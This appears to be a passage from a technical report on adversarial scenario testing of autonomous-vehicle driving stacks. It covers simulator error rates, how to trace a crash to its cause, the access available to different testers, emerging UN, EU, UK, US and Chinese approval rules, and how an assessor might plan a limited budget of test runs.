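A false failure wastes a track run and perhaps some days of an engineer's time. In the example, the tester needs an average of 1.7 track runs for each simulated failure they confirm. A false failure does more harm if nobody runs the track test, because a developer may then change the planner to handle a danger that doesn't exist and make it brake needlessly in ordinary traffic. An outside tester who publishes a false failure also loses credibility.

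A false pass is harder to notice, because a tester who takes only simulated failures to the track never sees one. In the example, it takes 20 track runs on average to find one real failure among the simulated passes. Those runs are worthwhile if missing the failure would be worse than doing 20 more runs, which is surely true of a fault that injures someone on the road.

Which error to reduce therefore depends on the purpose of the test. A tester collecting examples to improve a planner can accept many false passes. A tester making a safety claim should also send borderline passes, such as all scenarios in which the gap fell below two metres, to the accurate simulator or the track, and accept more false failures in return.

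### Tracing a failure to the planner

Before blaming the planner for a simulated crash, a tester can work through the following checks, starting with the ones that take the least effort:

1. Run the scenario again several times in the same simulator and record how often it crashes.
2. Run the unmodified scene with the same planner, simulator and image generator. If the planner crashes there too, the adversary isn't the cause.
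3. Compare the path the planner chose with the path the car drove. If the chosen path avoided the collision and the car didn't follow it, the fault lies in the controller or the vehicle model.
4. Give the planner true object positions instead of sensor data. If the crash disappears, the cause is in the perception software or in the rendered images, and a second renderer can help to tell them apart.
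5. Run the scenario in a simulator with different physics and different graphics.

In the fifth check, results from different simulators can agree for the wrong reason. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco first used a version of TCP trained in CARLA, and it failed consistently in all three of their simulators. They then retrained it on images from these simulators. A tester who took the agreement as proof would have blamed the network's driving, when the unfamiliar images were probably the problem. Testers should therefore first check that the planner drives normally on ordinary roads in each simulator. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco drove each network ten times over each of 16 simple roads in every simulator before they started the search.

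Agreement between simulators is also weaker evidence if they are alike. Udacity and Donkey both run on the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body, so a failure in both could still come from that simplification. BeamNG models a car body that deforms, so it provides a more independent check.

With black-box access, a tester can do the first two checks, and also the fifth if the stack runs in a second simulator. The third check needs the planner's chosen path, and the fourth needs a way to replace the perception software's output, which an end-to-end planner may not have.

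## Testing proprietary stacks from inside and outside the company

Tracing a crash to its cause requires rerunning the stack. Only the company can rerun a commercial stack in simulation, and what it is willing to run depends on who asks.

### Four testers

| Tester | Usual access | Searches that fit | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | White-box | All of them, including gradients, learned adversaries and PlanFuzz's distances to an unwanted decision | Failures that its own danger scores don't count |
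| Contracted assessor | Black-box, or gray-box if the contract provides for it | Bayesian optimization, KING's direct gradient, library correction | Number of runs, and what the contract allows the assessor to publish |
| Approval authority | The company's documents, plus tests that it requests | Finished scenarios, and short searches if the company lends its simulator | Staff, time and the quality of the company's simulator |
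| Unaffiliated researcher | No-query | Searches against open planners, then a few staged scenarios with a car bought for the purpose | No copy of the stack that runs in simulation |

A developer's biggest advantage over an outside assessor is the number of runs it can do. With 100 machines that each complete one run a minute, a company gets about a million runs a week, enough for 13,000 Bayesian searches of 75 queries. An assessor with 1,000 runs has enough for 13. But a developer can miss faults that an outsider would catch. For example, a team that scores only collisions would have passed most of the bad drives that Kim and colleagues found in Apollo.

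### What the UN rules let an authority do

In June 2026, the UN forum that writes vehicle rules adopted two identical sets of requirements for automated driving systems. According to the Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report, one set belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's approvals. The other belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but has no mutual recognition. The first set, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. It takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the agreement's parties object, according to the notification the United Nations (2026) sent on 30 July.

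Under both sets of rules, authorities judge a company mainly by its own evidence. Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), part of an online register of vehicle rules. A safety case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* notes that authorities audit the company's safety management. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's reading of the draft, adds that authorities may require demonstrations, audits or additional testing. Audits and documents show an authority how the company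 works but don't give it the planner's weights or code to search with.

An authority can also run confirmatory tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes two proposals from April 2026 on how to explain the relevant paragraph. They would give the assessor very different amounts of freedom. In the European Commission's version, the assessor selects scenarios and may draw on the system's description, its safety concept and the claims in the safety case. The tests may be virtual, and they may fall inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds and weather conditions for which the company designed the system. SAE, the automotive standards body, proposed that an assessor who wants additional scenarios should ask the manufacturer for more evidence under an agreed protocol. Confirmatory tests would then check that the manufacturer's own tests were accurate.

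The SAE version would catch a company that misreported its results, but it would be much less likely to catch one that never tried the right scenario, because the test only repeats the company's own scenarios. An assessor who wants to use scenarios from an adversarial search needs something like the Commission's version.

Under either version, much depends on the company's simulator. The Commission's text calls for virtual tests to stay within the scope and capability of the toolchain, meaning the company's simulation software and models. If the software can't accurately render a pedestrian behind a parked van, the assessor has to test the scene on a track. Manufacturers have to show that their virtual tools are credible, and a 10 June proposal, again summarized in GlobalAutoRegs, would require them to document each toolchain's scope and limitations. For adversarial scenarios, measured error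 rates, especially the false-pass rate, are more useful than a list of limitations.

The details are still unsettled. The forum may adopt a guidance document on both sets of rules in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). A British paper for an October 2026 meeting, listed in GlobalAutoRegs (2026), identifies requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provision.

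If mutual recognition lets a car approved in one member country of the 1958 agreement be sold in the others without further checks, the least demanding authority may in effect set the amount of testing for all of them. No company has yet had the chance to exploit this under Regulation 185.

### The European Union's own rule

Since 2022, EU Regulation 2022/1426 has allowed member states to approve fully automated vehicles, up to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. The regulation requires the manufacturer to file a credibility assessment, its results and their uncertainty, and a simulation handbook. The manufacturer also defines the acceptance criteria used to derive the system's validation targets. Approval authorities, or the technical services that work for them, then assess the system.

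The regulation does little to help an assessor use gray-box methods. It requires the vehicle to record events such as the start of an emergency operation or a collision, each with its reason, time, position and software version. It does not require the vehicle to record detections, predictions or trajectory costs, so an assessor who wants them has to get them from the company.

In March 2026, the European Commission lifted the registration limit for automated valet parking and added tests for it. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) gives the authority clear powers for this one use. The manufacturer selects the relevant scenarios from a list, but the authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand additional scenarios from the system's operational design domain. In one test, the assessor places the smallest object that the system is claimed to detect at up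 to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or just past the top of a ramp. Scenarios with stationary objects should be easier to reuse on another company's system than scenarios with a crossing car.

The valet-parking rule also treats unavoidable collisions differently from most published filters. At speeds up to 30 km/h, the system has to avoid colliding with anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in its path in the direction of driving. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6.5 m/s² needs 9.5 metres to stop from 30 km/h. If a pedestrian can step out from behind a pillar 5 metres ahead, the car has to stay below about 20 km/h there. A tester should therefore keep the collisions that no braking could have prevented, because they show where the system drives too fast for what it can see.

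### Britain, the United States and China

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally. The safety principles used in that judgement must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act gives the government powers to demand information from authorised companies, but leaves the details of the assessment to later rules, including any test scenarios and any method for validating simulators. In 2025, the government set the second half of 2027 as its target for putting the full system in place.

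In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't approve a driving system before sale, but it can investigate defects afterwards and demand records. American authorities therefore usually see a stack's failures after they happen on the road. The new global rules may change this only slowly. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of the text, or to explain in writing why it can't. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, and the proposed chapters include safety cases and advanced testing methods. The comment period runs until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

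China is preparing a mandatory standard that is more detailed than the global rules. *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the standard will add technical requirements for Level 3 systems, which hand control back to a driver on request, and Level 4 systems, which don't need a driver within their operational design domain. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reported in June 2026 that drafting was complete and the standard was going through approval. Its standardized test scenarios make results comparable between companies, but companies can also prepare for them. Until the standard is in force, it is hard to judge how far Chinese authorities will be able to add their own scenarios.

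### What developers report about their own tests

The most detailed published accounts of simulated safety tests by a robotaxi company come from Waymo itself. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers involved with Waymo's software. They report that it avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe. In the rest, another vehicle struck it from behind. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a wider programme that compares the software with a model of an attentive human driver, in scenarios drawn from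 human crashes, the company's own driving and expert judgement.

These are finished scenarios, like the ones an outside tester would bring. The reconstructed crashes were dangerous for the humans who had them, and nobody had searched for the conditions in which Waymo's software does worst. A search adapted to that software would probably find more collisions. Companies surely run such searches, but readers would learn far more about a stack's weak points if a company published the failure rate from one, along with the number of queries and a check that the scenarios were solvable. Outsiders also can't rerun any of these tests.

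Company researchers publish on adversarial search, but they usually target research planners. For example, some of the team that built the surrogates for SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive work at Mercedes-Benz, and the team attacked those two open planners, not a Mercedes product.

### How much access an audit needs

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than the ability to run an AI system. With queries alone, they say, an auditor can't study components separately, may get misleading results and learns little about how to repair a failure. White-box access allows stronger attacks and inspection of the system's internals. They also call for "outside-the-box" access to documents about training, data and internal evaluations. Their argument covers AI in general, so how strongly it applies to driving depends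 on how much internal access helps in finding dangerous traffic scenarios.

The driving evidence supports the part about diagnosis, since Kim and colleagues needed Apollo's internal messages to trace its bad drives to particular faults. PlanFuzz also used internal values to find the scene with the two cardboard boxes, which an auditor who could see only the car's path might have missed.

The case for access to weights is weaker when the goal is finding collisions. Neither the planner's gradients in KING nor its internal costs in AdvSim led to more collisions than a search that used only the planner's output. Both experiments used research planners, so weights could still matter more for a strong stack. But on current evidence, an auditor who has to choose should ask for more runs before weights.

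Companies that refuse access mainly argue that the planner's code and weights are trade secrets, that a leak would help attackers, and that supervised access takes up engineers' time and computing resources. Casper and colleagues answer that remote interfaces, secure rooms and contracts can limit the risks, as they do in other industries.

A list of a planner's failures can be as sensitive as its weights, because someone who knows that two boxes at a certain distance will stop a car can put them there without any access to the software. An audit contract needs to settle who receives the list, how long the company has to fix the faults, and when the auditor may publish them. Extensive query access is also a risk, since someone could use the recorded inputs and outputs to train a copy of the planner.

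The secrecy argument also applies between companies. A carmaker may buy its stack from a supplier and then apply for approval of the whole vehicle. It may then be responsible for the vehicle while having only black-box access to the driving software. A British paper on approving driving systems separately from cars, listed in GlobalAutoRegs, names independent audits as a benefit and the possible withholding of information as a challenge.

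### Open stacks as stand-ins

A tester without access to a commercial stack can search open software for faults that the commercial stack may share. Apollo and Autoware are the open stacks closest in structure to a modular commercial one. Both keep too large a margin around roadside objects. A commercial stack may well do the same, and a tester can check this on a track in an afternoon with two boxes.

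Open end-to-end planners such as DiffusionDrive resemble the newer commercial systems in design, but they are smaller, trained on far less data and usually lack the safety checks that a company would put around a network. Many of their collisions may simply reflect limited training. Open-weight driving models from industry could make better surrogates. Nvidia publishes the weights of its Alpamayo model and expects developers to adapt it for their own stacks. If a company did so, the open model would share part of its training with the commercial one, so a tester could build a surrogate much closer to the target than usual. It is unknown how many weaknesses would survive the adaptation, though many of the fixed scenarios found against AIM-BEV stopped working after a little extra training.

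No published study appears to have taken adversarial scenarios found against an open stack, run them on a commercial one, and reported the commercial stack's collision rate with and without the adversary. In their published track work, Fremont and colleagues moved scenarios from simulation to a real car, not from one company's software to another's. The transfer ratios between open research planners are the nearest substitute, but it is unknown whether the ratio for a commercial stack would be higher or lower.

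A company could do this study more easily than anyone else. It would need to run one public scenario set on its own stack, once with the adversaries and once without, and publish both rates, which would reveal nothing about its code.

### Arrangements between full access and none

With a simulator interface, the company keeps the stack on its own computers, and the assessor sends scenario files and receives results. If the interface returns only "collision" or "no collision", a search has no feedback to guide it until it finds the first crash. If it returns the ego vehicle's path, the assessor can compute any danger score and use KING's direct gradient. The path reveals much less than the planner's internal signals would, and the company could return it without the camera images.

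A sealed test set is a set of scenarios that the assessor prepares and the company sees only when the test starts. The assessor can publish a cryptographic hash of the set in advance, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. The company fixes its software version before the test, and the assessor can record it in the report using the software identification number that the EU's rule already requires for approved systems. These steps protect both sides, but each set works only once for a given company because the company sees the scenarios once they have run.

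An assessor with contractual access to a stack's internal signals rarely needs every message. For a modular stack, three signals cover most of the diagnostic checks: when the stack first detected the adversary, where it expected the adversary to go, and which path it chose. End-to-end systems are harder to assess. According to the October papers in GlobalAutoRegs, Japan has asked for a review of how the UN rules handle them, citing limited visibility into their decisions, poor reproducibility and the difficulty of finding causes after an accident. But they still produce a planned path, and some choose it from several scored candidates. A contract can cover these outputs without giving the assessor access to the network.

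A reactive adversary policy has to run alongside the stack, so an assessor who uses one can bring it to the company's premises, run it in the simulator there and leave with only the agreed results. This takes more preparation than sending files, because the policy has to work in an unfamiliar simulator and the assessor should first run it there on an open planner to check that it still causes collisions.

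In all four arrangements, the company could run a more cautious version of the stack than the one on the road. The assessor can guard against this by staging a few of the simulated scenarios with a car taken from ordinary production and comparing its path with the simulated path.

### An assessment with 1,000 runs

Suppose an authority has a simulator interface that returns the ego path, and the company grants 1,000 runs. At a minute per run on one machine, they take about 17 hours. The assessor has already searched several open planners and has a pool of solvable scenarios. The runs could be divided like this:

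| Runs | Use |
|---|---|
| 280 | Finished scenarios, 14 each of 20 types, one run each |
| 280 | The same scenes before the search changed them |
| 300 | Bayesian optimization on four scenes, 75 runs each |
| 140 | Five repeats each of up to 28 collisions |

Most of the runs go to finished scenarios because they need so few runs on the target. Let $\Delta$ be the rise in the target's collision rate after a search of $n$ runs per scene against the target itself. Each run then yields $\Delta/n$ additional collisions. A finished scenario with transfer ratio $r$ yields $r\Delta$ but takes two runs, one with the adversary and one without. Finished scenarios therefore find more collisions per run if

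$$\frac{r\Delta}{2} > \frac{\Delta}{n}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad r > \frac{2}{n}$$

With 75 queries, the threshold is 0.027. At AdvSim's average ratio of 0.17, finished scenarios find about six times as many collisions per run as searching on the target, so even poor transfer is worthwhile when runs on the target are scarce.

Assuming the 20-point rise that AdvSim's Bayesian search achieved against P3, the 280 finished scenarios would cause about ten additional collisions and the four searches about one. A commercial stack would probably collide less often than P3, which would lower both numbers. Their relative size depends only on the number of queries and the transfer ratio, which is unknown for a commercial stack. If the ratio is close to zero, only the searches will find anything, so it is worth keeping 300 runs for them. The assessor should run the finished scenarios first, then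 start the searches from the four scenes in which the stack came closest to a collision.

The assessor should settle on a definition of a fault before the first run. UN News (2026) reports that the UN rules expect a system to match or exceed a competent human driver. The number of collisions counted as faults depends heavily on the model used for that driver. In the CARS experiments, 97.1% of the collisions counted against the planner under the strictest of three models, but only 73.8% counted under all three, according to *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*.

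If the stack passes all 280 finished scenarios, its true collision rate on scenarios of this kind is below 1.1% at 95% confidence. This is not a crash rate per kilometre, because the pool doesn't reflect how often each situation occurs in traffic. With only 14 runs of each type, the test also gives little information about any single type.

The result also applies only to the version of the software tested. After an update, the assessor could rerun the scenarios that caused collisions and replace the rest with newly drawn ones. Rerunning only the old set would mostly show whether the company had fixed the faults it was told about.

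### When the test scenarios are public

Published scenario sets become less useful for testing once developers train on them. The code, model and data for Challenger are public. Xu and colleagues offer the scenes for audits before deployment and say they don't intend the videos for training a deployed system, but nothing prevents a company from training on them.

Training on adversarial scenes is legitimate in itself, since it also made DiffusionDrive safer on a separate benchmark. But a planner tested on its training scenes may have learned where a particular car will appear, so an authority can't use the score to judge how the planner would handle a similar car two metres further on.

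An authority can generate new scenarios with the same method as the public ones to check whether a stack does better on scenarios it could have seen. Suppose a stack collides in 4 of 200 public scenarios (2%) and 16 of 200 new ones (8%). The 6-point difference has a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 10 points, which is good evidence that the stack does better on the public scenarios. With 50 scenarios in each set, the same rates would not be enough to show a difference. The authority also needs to run a planner that never trained on the public set. If that planner also does worse on the new scenarios, the new scenarios are harder.

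The authority could also publish the types of scenario and the range of each speed and distance, then pick the actual values at random for each assessment and keep them secret. The ranges would need to be wide, because companies will tune their stacks to them. If the ranges stopped at lane centres 3.8 metres apart, the test would never include the 3.88 metres at which Apollo refused to change lanes. For valet parking, the EU authority could test beyond such a range because it has the right to demand additional scenarios.
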